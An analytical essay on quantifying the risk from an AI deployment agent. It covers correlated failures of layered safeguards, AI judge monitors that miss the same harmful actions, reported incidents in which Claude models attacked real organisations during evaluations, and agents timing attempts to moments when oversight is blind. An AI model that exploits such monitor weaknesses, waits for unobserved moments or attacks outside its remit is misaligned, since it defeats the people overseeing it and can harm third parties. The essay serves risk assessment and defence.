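Yang also expresses the result as a number of layers. If $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates and $P$ is their joint miss rate, then

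$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

is the number of independent layers that would do equally well. Haiku and Opus together are worth 1.32 layers. By the same measure, the deployment agent's three layers are worth just under two if beta is 0.1.

These results depend on whether escalations count as catches. A judge could answer "review", which passes the action to a person, and the figures so far count this as a catch. GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 actions, so its miss rate is 1.4% if escalations count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. When they count as misses, any two of the four judges are worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and the rule layer with any one judge is worth 1.86 to 2.09. Counting escalations as misses suits the deployment agent better. If its monitor passes doubtful actions to the engineer, an assessor who counts these as caught and then multiplies by the engineer's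 miss rate credits the engineer twice.

Using judges from different companies helped very little. When Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, its misses coincided with the other judges' misses about as strongly as the Claude models' misses did with one another. It can also be hard to know which model is judging. In 50 of the 112 batches that Yang sent to Claude Opus 5, an older version answered, and in 36 of those 50, only a field in the log showed the change.

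There are several reasons not to copy the 0.46 into another assessment. People and language models wrote the test actions, and no attacker adapted to the safeguards. None of the layers was a human reviewer or an access limit, so the figure is some evidence about adding a second AI judge to the deployment agent's monitor but little evidence about the engineer. It is also an average over easy and hard actions. Yang estimates that differences in difficulty account for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the method, and concludes that the data can't determine the exact share.

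The good result for the rule layer is less certain than the bad result for the judges. It is based on seven joint misses, and the 95% range for the joint miss rate is about 0.5% to 2.6%. The upper end corresponds to a beta of about 0.12. Yang therefore reports that the study detected no dependence but did not establish independence. The rule layer and the test actions also both come from Yang's own safety software project. On 558 risky pieces of code from another team, every safeguard missed most cases, and the pairing of the rule layer with a judge was only about midway between complete dependence and independence.

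Yang found one earlier measurement of this kind. Alotaibi and colleagues (2026) studied seven defences built around a single language model and found that failures were positively correlated in all fifteen pairs they could measure. Their attacker did adapt, but the defences all depended on the same model, so their failures were unlikely to be independent.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

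Research on exam questions suggests that the judges' shared misses are part of a wider pattern. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on the second (13% expected by chance). Models agreed more in their errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after allowing for these similarities.

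Something similar happens when better manufacturing removes a pump's independent failures and leaves the shared ones. Beta between AI monitors may therefore rise as models improve, even while joint failures become rarer. The 60% describes only cases in which both models are already wrong and doesn't show how often that happens, so it is not a beta.

In a second experiment, which is closer to monitoring, Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others, using its own answers as the key. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for some models from the grader's own company. So a monitor that is more capable than the agent doesn't solve the problem by itself.

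*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* shows that the rule for combining verdicts matters a lot. In this 2026 benchmark, a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions, so a safeguard that stops the agent after a single alarm could do much better than one that waits for a majority, though any one model's false alarm would also stop the agent. All fifteen models were wrong on the remaining 1.6% of questions, which is far more than if their errors were independent. Even if each model were wrong half the time, fifteen independent models would all be wrong on only about one question in 33,000.

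In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask a similar question about methods for keeping a model from attempting harm, which in the deployment example lower the 0.02 probability of an attempt. To see how far the methods would fail together, they checked seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that only pretends to share human goals.

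Three methods that are easy to add to current systems have nearly the same weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and training a strong model on a weaker one's judgements. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, and the last two are also vulnerable to collusion between AI systems. Two other methods complement each other better: debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes how a model represents concepts internally. The only condition that defeats both is that the model generalises from its training in a dangerous way, which threatens six of the seven methods.

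Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of its entries are uncertain. For example, their table shows no vulnerability to deception or collusion for the method iterated amplification, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. Counting shared conditions also doesn't produce a probability, since one likely condition can matter more than five unlikely ones. The analysis does show that an assessor shouldn't lower the 0.02 by a factor of ten for each training method the developer has used.

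### When three layers are worse than two

Correlated failures can change which set of safeguards is better. Suppose a company can use either three similar AI judges or a rule layer with one judge, and each layer misses 10% of harmful actions. Multiplication gives joint miss rates of 0.001 for the three judges and 0.01 for the two diverse layers, so the judges look ten times safer. With a beta of 0.46 for the judges and 0.01 for the diverse pair, the rates are

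$$0.046 + 0.054^3 \approx 0.046 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.001 + 0.099^2 \approx 0.011.$$

The three judges are now about four times riskier than the diverse pair. The 0.01 for the pair is optimistic, but even at 0.12, which is still consistent with Yang's data, the pair's joint rate is only 0.020, less than half that of the judges.

The beta-factor model is weaker in assuming that any harmful action that gets past two judges also gets past the third, since the third may catch some of these actions. The ranking stays reversed as long as more than 1.08% of harmful actions get past all three judges, or about 11% of the actions that any one judge misses.

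In Yang's data, the share was well above that. The three Claude judges all missed the same 26 actions, which is 44% of the misses by Haiku or Opus and 27% of those by Sonnet, the least accurate of the three. Multiplying the miss rates predicts that all three judges would miss only one action together, compared with the actual 26. For the rule layer and Opus, it predicts eight shared misses, and there were seven.

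The reversal doesn't hold for every panel. If escalations count as catches, adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges cuts their joint misses to 5, fewer than the 7 for the rule layer paired with Opus. If they count as misses, the four judges jointly miss 19, while the rule layer paired with any one judge misses at most 14.

The rule layer also has to be good at the task. On a set of cloud-computing actions that its rules didn't target, it missed 53%, so it lets through about half of whatever its partner misses. On this set, pairs containing the rule layer did better than pairs of judges in at most one of Yang's twelve comparisons. Adding rules for cloud computing reduced the rule layer's own miss rate over all 560 actions from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting escalations as misses. But the new rules added nothing to any panel of three judges, because the panels had already caught every action that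 the new rules caught. A company that chose its safeguards by their individual miss rates would have paid for this improvement and gained no protection.

### Did one error defeat several barriers?

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) provides a real case in which to look for a common cause. In the exercises it describes, Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The prompt told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the exercises. In six runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

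The connection error defeated one barrier, the isolation of the machines. Most of the other barriers were missing for other reasons. Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that normally prevent misuse, because the exercises were meant to measure what the models could do. Nobody had checked every route to the internet beforehand or was watching the logs in real time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, concedes that the company was "largely relying on a single layer of defense". So the problem was mainly that there were too few barriers, and only partly that barriers failed together. An assessor who had multiplied miss rates for isolation, monitoring and log review would have counted layers that didn't exist.

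But the misunderstanding also made the prompt false, and a model that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to hold back. So one cause removed a safeguard and probably also made a harmful attempt more likely. The deployment model doesn't allow for this, because it uses the same probability of an attempt, 0.02, whether or not the settings file is wrong. Suppose it rises to 0.2 in the one task in 200 with a bad file. The average probability of an attempt rises only from 0.02 to 0.0209, but the risk of the task rises from 0.00023 to about 0.0011. An assessor should therefore check whether each shared cause affects the agent as well as the safeguards.

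Anthropic became less certain about how much the false prompt mattered. In July the company said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic described that claim as too strong. Its researchers reran parts of the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code repository. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model's behaviour did not meaningfully change. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised its target as a real company, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

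The September assessment also provides evidence about common context. Anthropic ran the records of the three original incidents through two of its monitors, one that blocks actions before the agent carries them out and one that flags them afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Actions the first monitor would have blocked | Would the second monitor have flagged the incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably not; it flagged about 1% of actions |
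| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Yes; it flagged about half of the actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Yes, but only because the model had written that it caused harm |

Mythos 5's written reasoning led the second monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions instead of 1%. The text that accompanied the harmful behaviour also disabled a check on it, much as the misleading log did in the deployment example. But removing the reasoning isn't always better, because for the internal research model, the reasoning was the only part of the record that the monitor flagged.

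Each monitor did badly on one of the three incidents, but on a different one. If this pattern were typical, the two would fail together less often than independent layers do, which can happen when actions that are hard for one to catch are easy for the other. Three incidents are far too few to establish that. The company also ran these tests on its own monitors, using incidents it already knew about. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate.

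### Can this work without a failure database?

Nuclear analysts estimate beta from decades of plant records. A sceptic could object that AI assessors have nothing similar and can only guess. Public records of AI incidents are indeed a poor substitute. An entry such as OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, records that something went wrong. To estimate beta, an analyst also needs the cases in which one layer failed and another caught the problem, and these rarely become public.

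Companies have more information, but it is easy to misread. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case of similar severity. Dividing four by 481 million would give a low but meaningless failure rate, because most of those runs probably never had a misconfigured connection to exploit. The number of incidents found also depends on the search, since the first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the four.

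The nuclear data are more limited than the objection implies. The estimate for motor-driven pumps that fail to start rests on four common-cause events, and industries without such records use checklists. An AI assessor can start with a range of betas. For the deployment agent, a beta of 0.01 gives a risk of 0.00004, a beta of 0.1 gives 0.00021, and a beta of 0.46 gives 0.00092. The highest risk is 23 times the lowest, but even the lowest is twice the naive figure. If the decision would be the same across this range, the assessor doesn't need a better estimate of beta.

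If the decision does depend on beta, AI safeguards have an advantage over pumps, because testers can plant as many harmful actions as they like. Haiku and Opus produced 29 double misses in 560 attempts. Another 60 actions got past exactly one of them, so the formula that nuclear analysts use for components tested together gives

$$\beta = \frac{2 \times 29}{60 + 2 \times 29} \approx 0.49.$$

This is slightly higher than 0.46 because it also counts the misses that coincided by chance.

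For the deployment agent, a test with 1,000 planted actions should produce about one triple miss if the layers are independent and about eleven if beta is 0.1. If the layers are independent, five or more triple misses would occur in only about one in 270 such tests. Testers should mix the actions that get past the monitor with ordinary work, so that the engineer doesn't expect every action to be harmful.

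The planted actions have to go through the same settings file, log and review queue as the real task. Testers who build a clean copy of the system will miss any configuration error in the original. The resulting beta also applies only to the kinds of action the testers thought of planting, and an agent that chooses when to act may find others.

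## What upper bound holds if the agent can choose when to fail?

The nuclear models allow failures to coincide, but in all of them the timing of a failure doesn't depend on how well the other components are working. In these models, a pump is no more likely to break down when its backup is out for maintenance. But an agent that can recognise weak oversight may wait for it before acting.

Suppose a monitor works perfectly 90% of the time and misses everything the other 10%. Testers who plant harmful actions at random times will measure a miss rate of 0.1. If the agent attempts harm only during that 10%, the miss rate on its attempts is 1. Both rates are correct because the testers' rate averages over time, while the other averages over the agent's attempts.

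Let $m$ be the monitor's miss rate at a given moment and $a$ the probability that the agent makes an attempt then. The miss rate on real attempts is

$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[am]}{\mathrm{E}[a]} = \mathrm{E}[m] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,m)}{\mathrm{E}[a]}.$$

Random testing measures only the monitor's average miss rate, $\mathrm{E}[m]$. The covariance between the agent's attempts and the miss rate is zero if the attempts are independent of the monitor's state, and positive if the agent chooses times when the monitor is more likely to miss. This is strategic dependence. The agent doesn't have to be very accurate at choosing these times. If the monitor is blind 10% of the time, and the agent can tell whether it is blind with 90% accuracy and acts only when it thinks so, the miss rate on its attempts is 0.5.

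Several independent layers don't solve the problem. Suppose the deployment agent's three layers are each blind in 10% of hours, independently. All three are blind together in one hour out of 1,000, but two weeks contain 336 hours, so the chance of at least one such hour is about 29%. If the agent can recognise such an hour and is willing to wait for it, the risk of the task is $0.02 \times 0.29 \approx 0.006$, nearly 300 times the naive estimate of 0.00002. The beta factor is zero here, so a common-cause model would give the same naive estimate.

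### The same argument about terrorism

Terrorism analysts had this dispute earlier. The US Department of Homeland Security used methods based on the formula

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Threat} \times \text{Vulnerability} \times \text{Consequence},$$

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the damage. In the deployment example, the threat is 0.02 and the vulnerability is 0.001, the product of the three miss rates.

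Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the formula ignores correlations among its components. He adds that the resulting risks can't simply be added, that the scores don't show how best to spend a defence budget, and that the values for the three components are subjective and ambiguous.

A correlation can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, two sites each face a 10% chance of attack this year. The first has perfect guards on half of all days and none on the others, so its average vulnerability is 0.5. The second always has a vulnerability of 0.6. The formula gives 0.05 for the first site and 0.06 for the second. But if attackers come to the first site only on unguarded days, its true figure is 0.10. Cox's alternative is a two-level model, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and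 then chooses a defence accordingly.

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) identify a problem with defining vulnerability as the probability that an attack succeeds "given that it occurs", because the attacker chooses when to strike. Suppose an attacker strikes only on days when the chance of success is at least $p$, and that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 each day. An attacker who strikes on the first day, whatever the chance, succeeds half the time. One who waits for a chance of at least 0.9 succeeds 95% of the time and waits ten days on average. The target is the same in both cases, so vulnerability depends partly on the attacker's decision rule.

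An estimate can also become wrong because the attacker reads it. Brown and Cox describe a defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood and an attacker who always picks the one in the middle, so the attacks ranked most likely have a probability of zero. This matters for an agent only if it can see the assessment, which is a good reason to keep the document out of the files the agent works on.

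Their main example works without a leak. An attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A success kills a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from a success to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both. A defender using a conventional analysis would expect plan B and spend the whole budget on it. But the attacker may be able to find out first whether a plan will work. The table extends their calculation to every combination and gives the expected deaths.

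| What the attacker can find out | Defend A | Defend B | Defend both lightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last row, the attacker uses A if both would work and gives up if neither would. Defending B is best only if the attacker can learn nothing useful. A defender who doesn't know which row applies can choose the defence with the least bad worst case, which is to split the budget. Brown and Cox call this approach robust optimisation.

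More data on past attacks may not help either. In another of their invented examples, type A attacks succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks 11%, so the defender would strengthen the defences against A. But elite attackers had carried out most of the A attacks, and ordinary ones nearly all of the B attacks. Within each group, B worked about twice as often as A, so strengthening the defences against A would make things worse by pushing attackers towards B. A company could make the same mistake with a record of which safeguards its agents got past, if the more capable agents had mostly faced one of them.

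### What did the defenders of PRA reply?

Ezell and colleagues had argued, in the 2010 article that Brown and Cox criticized, that every probability is conditional on what the analyst knows, so a probability about a terrorist is no different in kind from one about an earthquake. Ezell and Collins answered the critique in a letter, which Brown and Cox quote in their rejoinder, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011). In the letter, Ezell and Collins point out that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and object that toy examples don't prove that the alternative methods would work at full scale.

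Brown and Cox respond that analysts can't use knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They also dispute the letter's appeal to a government crisis-forecasting system that had to be 80% accurate. An evaluation of that system found that a naive model could come close to 80% by using past values of the event it was predicting, but such a model misses every new outbreak of conflict.

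Probability theory allows a deliberate act to have a probability, and Brown and Cox calculate several such probabilities themselves once they have specified what the attacker can find out. They also say that decision trees or game trees could model this. So the product formula is valid if vulnerability means the conditional probability of success at the moment the attacker would choose. They object to taking that number from somewhere else, such as an average over random moments. The complaint about scale is fair, though. Brown and Cox say that better analysis "is easy", but a counterexample with two plans doesn't show how to list everything an opponent might learn about a large system.

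Unlike terrorism analysts, AI assessors can run the same agent thousands of times. This helps less if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### Bounds that don't require a model of the agent

An assessor who can't say how the agent chooses its moments can still limit the risk from above. For any events, however they depend on one another,

$$P(\text{all occur}) \le \min(p_1, \dots, p_n), \qquad P(\text{any occurs}) \le p_1 + \dots + p_n.$$

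These are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. The first holds because the events can all occur together only when the least likely one occurs. The second holds because adding the probabilities counts every case at least once.

Suppose first that the three miss rates of 0.1 hold for real attempts, but the assessor knows nothing about how the layers' failures are related. All three miss at most 10% of attempts, so the risk of the task is at most

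$$0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.002.$$

The beta-factor model gives this bound when beta is 1, and the bound would be exact if the layers missed exactly the same actions. If the miss rates on real attempts are also unknown, they could all be 1, which leaves only the probability of an attempt, 0.02.

| What the assessor still assumes | Risk of the task | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Tested miss rates hold, and layers fail independently | 0.00002 | estimate |
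| Tested miss rates hold, and a tenth of each is shared | 0.00021 | estimate |
| Tested miss rates hold for real attempts | 0.002 | upper bound |
| Only the probability of an attempt is right | 0.02 | upper bound |

Each step down the table removes an assumption and raises the figure about tenfold. If the agent can choose when to fail, the lowest upper bound the assessor can justify is therefore a thousand times higher than 0.00002.

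The 1975 American reactor safety study, WASH-1400, used the same upper bound. Its appendix on common-mode failures (published in one volume with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study*, 1975) adds a condition that explains the gap between the last two rows. The failure probability for a single component has to include any mechanism that makes the components fail together, unless including it would hardly change that probability. For example, if a bad design might disable both pumps, the failure rate for one pump has to include failures caused by bad design.

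A configuration error in one task out of 200 meets this condition well enough, since including it raises each miss rate from 0.1 to about 0.105 and the bound from 0.002 to 0.0021. An agent's choice of timing does not meet the condition, because tests at random moments leave it out, and including it could raise the miss rate from 0.1 to 1. This is how the risk in the example with the blind hours could reach 0.006, three times the supposed bound.

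The 0.002 figure also depends on the agent getting only one try, or on the first alert ending the run. If an alert only blocks that attempt and the agent makes five attempts, then by the sum bound the miss rate for the run could be as high as 0.5, and the risk as high as 0.01.

The sum bound is also useful for revising the 0.02 probability of an attempt. Suppose that figure covered only misuse by the agent itself, and the assessor now puts the chance that an outsider hijacks the agent at 0.01. The probability of an attempt of either kind is then at most 0.03, whether or not the two are related.

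An assessor with good evidence about one pair of layers can use it to bound the risk, because all three layers can't miss together more often than any two of them do. If the monitor and the access limits miss independently on real attempts, the risk is at most $0.02 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0002$, whatever the engineer's misses depend on.

### The square-root method

WASH-1400 often needed a single number instead of the wide range between independence and complete dependence. For example, if technicians have a 0.001 probability of miscalibrating each of two sets of amplifiers, the probability that they miscalibrate both is between 0.000001 (independence) and 0.001 (complete dependence). The study took the geometric midpoint, which is the square root of the product of the two ends, or about 0.00003. It treated this as the median of a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the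 probability follows a bell curve.

For the deployment agent, the same method gives

$$\sqrt{0.00002 \times 0.002} = 0.0002.$$

This midpoint happens to equal the bound for an independent pair, but no argument shows that the risk is at most 0.0002. With the same information, it could be ten times higher. The midpoint also depends just as much on the lower end of the range, and independence does not give the lowest possible risk. Three events with a probability of 0.1 each may never occur together, so the true lower bound is zero. The geometric midpoint would then also be zero, which nobody would accept as an estimate.

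The commission set up an independent group in 1977 to review WASH-1400. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) call the criticism of the square-root method "entirely justified". Their example is the failure of three neighbouring control rods, which absorb neutrons to shut a reactor down. One rod fails with a probability of $10^{-4}$. In WASH-1400's lower model, the failures are independent, which gives $10^{-12}$. In its upper model, all three rods fail in 1% of the cases in which one does, which gives $10^{-6}$. The geometric mean of the two is $10^{-9}$.

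Lewis and colleagues consider the lower figure absurd and see no reason to think the upper one lies symmetrically opposite it. An ordinary average of the two figures would have been about 500 times the midpoint. The upper figure was not a true bound either, because the probability would be $10^{-4}$ if one rod's failure always meant that three rods failed.

During a test, operators found the emergency shutdown system of a German reactor inoperable, the only such failure that the commission's staff counted in 659 reactor-years. From this, and allowing for monthly tests, Lewis and colleagues estimated a chance of about 0.00006 that such a system fails when needed, four to five times the WASH-1400 estimate. One event is weak evidence, but one would expect a method that averages in an impossibly low figure to underestimate the risk.

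The group found the general methodology of PRA sound. It could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it found that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. Where data are scarce, Lewis and colleagues prefer to give bounds rather than a single number, and to carry the uncertainty through every later step. They add that bounds must be reasonably narrow to be useful.

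### Carrying the bounds through a calculation

The Fréchet bounds assume the 0.02 and the 0.1 are known exactly, but both are uncertain. Probability bounds analysis drops this assumption. In the simplest version, each input is an interval, and the analyst calculates the lowest and highest results those intervals allow.

Suppose the probability of an attempt is between 0.005 and 0.05, and each layer's miss rate on real attempts is between 0.05 and 0.3. If the layers are independent, the risk is between about 0.0000006 and 0.0014. With no assumption about dependence, it is between 0 and 0.015. The analyst can assume independence where there is evidence for it and use Fréchet bounds elsewhere.

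An assessor often knows more than an interval but less than a full probability distribution. The method then uses a probability box, which is a pair of curves that enclose every distribution consistent with the evidence. For example, the assessor may be at least 95% sure that the probability of an attempt is at most 0.02, and at least 95% sure that the monitor's miss rate on real attempts is at most 0.1. The chance that either limit is wrong is at most 10% by the sum bound, so the assessor can be at least 90% sure that the risk is at most 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, even if one misunderstanding could make both limits wrong.

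Dependence between the two errors greatly affects the average risk, even though independence would raise the confidence level only from 90% to 90.25%. In the worst case, both limits are wrong in the same 5% of cases and harm is certain in those, so the average risk is about 0.05. If the two errors never coincide, it is at most 0.008. A statement such as "90% sure that the risk is below 0.002" leaves out the cases that could account for most of the risk.

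### When is a product justified?

Multiplication is safe in one special case. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) works it out for safety systems with two software channels, either of which is enough to prevent an accident. Channel A is complex and presumably contains faults, so its developers claim only that it rarely fails. Channel B is so simple and so extensively analyzed that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails.

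Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails when needed, and $q_B$ the probability that B is not perfect. If B is perfect, the system can't fail. If B is not perfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times q_B.$$

We usually can't simply multiply the two channels' probabilities, because both channels may fail on the same difficult inputs. That problem doesn't arise here because whether a channel is perfect doesn't depend on the input. A channel that fails on 1% of inputs may fail on exactly those where the other channel also fails, but a channel with a 99% chance of being perfect has a 99% chance of failing on no inputs.

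Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) note in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* that the result holds at the aleatory level, that is, for the actual values of the two probabilities. An assessor who is unsure of those values must account for their covariance again. If the developers of both channels may have relied on the same faulty specification, both probabilities could be higher than expected, and the product of their averages is lower than the average of their product.

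No one could plausibly call an AI monitor or a human reviewer perfect, but a simple access limit is more likely to be. Suppose a few lines of ordinary code are meant to keep the deployment agent out of the customer database, which it doesn't need, and there is a 1% chance that the code has a gap. Suppose also that the probability that the agent tries to reach the database is 0.02, and the monitor's miss rate is 0.1.

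| How the agent behaves | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Its attempts have nothing to do with the monitor or the gap | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00002 |
| It acts when the monitor is blind | 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 |
| It acts only if it has found a gap | 0.01 |

The first bound equals the naive estimate but, unlike that estimate, is supported by a sound argument. The second holds whenever the agent chooses to act, because there is no good moment to choose if there is no gap. In the third case, whether the agent tries depends on whether there is a gap, so the two probabilities can no longer be multiplied, and the bound is the smaller of the two. Littlewood and Rushby's result therefore protects against an agent that chooses when to act, but not fully against one that looks for a gap before deciding whether to try.

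It also does not cover the access the job requires. The agent has to be able to change the deployment system, so even a perfect access limit would allow that.

### Are the bounds too loose?

Bounds like these mostly can't rank tasks, which is what a rating scheme is for. For example, a second task might have the same probability of an attempt as the deployment task but a single safeguard, with a miss rate of 0.05. Naive multiplication gives this second task a risk of 0.001, fifty times that of the deployment task. The Fréchet bounds reverse the order, with at most 0.002 for the deployment task and 0.001 for the second. If the miss rates on real attempts are unknown, the upper bound is 0.02 for both tasks.

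Which task is riskier depends on whether more than 5% of harmful actions get past all three of the first task's layers, which we can't tell from these numbers. Bounds rank two tasks with certainty only if the highest possible risk of one is below the lowest possible risk of the other, which can't happen here because the lower bounds are zero. The bounds also add up across tasks. For fifty such tasks a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at most 0.1 using the third row of the earlier table, and at most 1, which is uninformative, using the fourth.

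A bound can still settle a decision without ranking anything. WASH-1400 used its bound mainly as a check. In a number of systems, a single component could already cause the whole system to fail, so even the largest possible contribution from common causes, about 0.001, made little difference to the total. The study looked more closely only at systems where that contribution did make a difference. A company that would accept a risk of one in 400 can stop at the bound of 0.002, if it trusts the miss rates on real attempts. If a company requires one in 10,000, the bound shows that approval would rest entirely on assumptions about dependence and the agent's behaviour.

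Measuring the monitor's miss rate in its worst condition can also tighten the bounds. No matter when the agent chooses to act, the miss rate on its attempts is a weighted average of the monitor's miss rates at those moments, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If the monitor misses 30% of harmful actions in its worst condition, the risk is at most $0.02 \times 0.3 = 0.006$. Testers therefore need to look for the worst condition instead of averaging over all conditions.

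Bounding the miss rate in every condition takes many tests. To be 95% confident that a monitor's miss rate is below 1% in one condition, testers need about 300 planted actions without a miss. With twenty conditions, a 5% chance of error in each could add up to 100%, so the sum bound leaves no overall confidence. Reaching 95% overall takes about 600 actions per condition, or 12,000 in all. Even then, the highest miss rate that testers find is a bound only for the conditions they thought to test.

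A less demanding approach is to make the gaps in review unpredictable. If the company holds each action the agent submits and only then decides at random whether to review it, skipping 10% of actions, the agent can't time its harmful actions to avoid review. The covariance is then zero, and the share of harmful actions that skip review is 0.1 whatever the agent does.

Hard limits on access instead reduce the damage an agent can do. Brown and Cox recommend the US military's approach to infrastructure, which is to ask what the worst attack within an opponent's capabilities would do, without estimating its likelihood. For the deployment agent, this means assuming that it will attempt harm and asking what its credentials allow. If each set of credentials opens only one server, and an engineer has to issue a new set for the next, a single undetected action can't reach every server.

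Removing a route to catastrophe that half of the attempts would have used doesn't necessarily halve the 0.02 bound, because the agent may switch to another route. The bound falls only to the extent that the remaining routes can't lead to the same harm.

The 0.02 is also the least reliable number in the calculation. It comes from judgement, and an agent that attempts harm only under weak oversight may show no sign of this in closely watched tests. An assessor who doesn't trust it can only use a bound that doesn't depend on the agent's intentions, such as the 0.01 for a gap in the code that guards the database.
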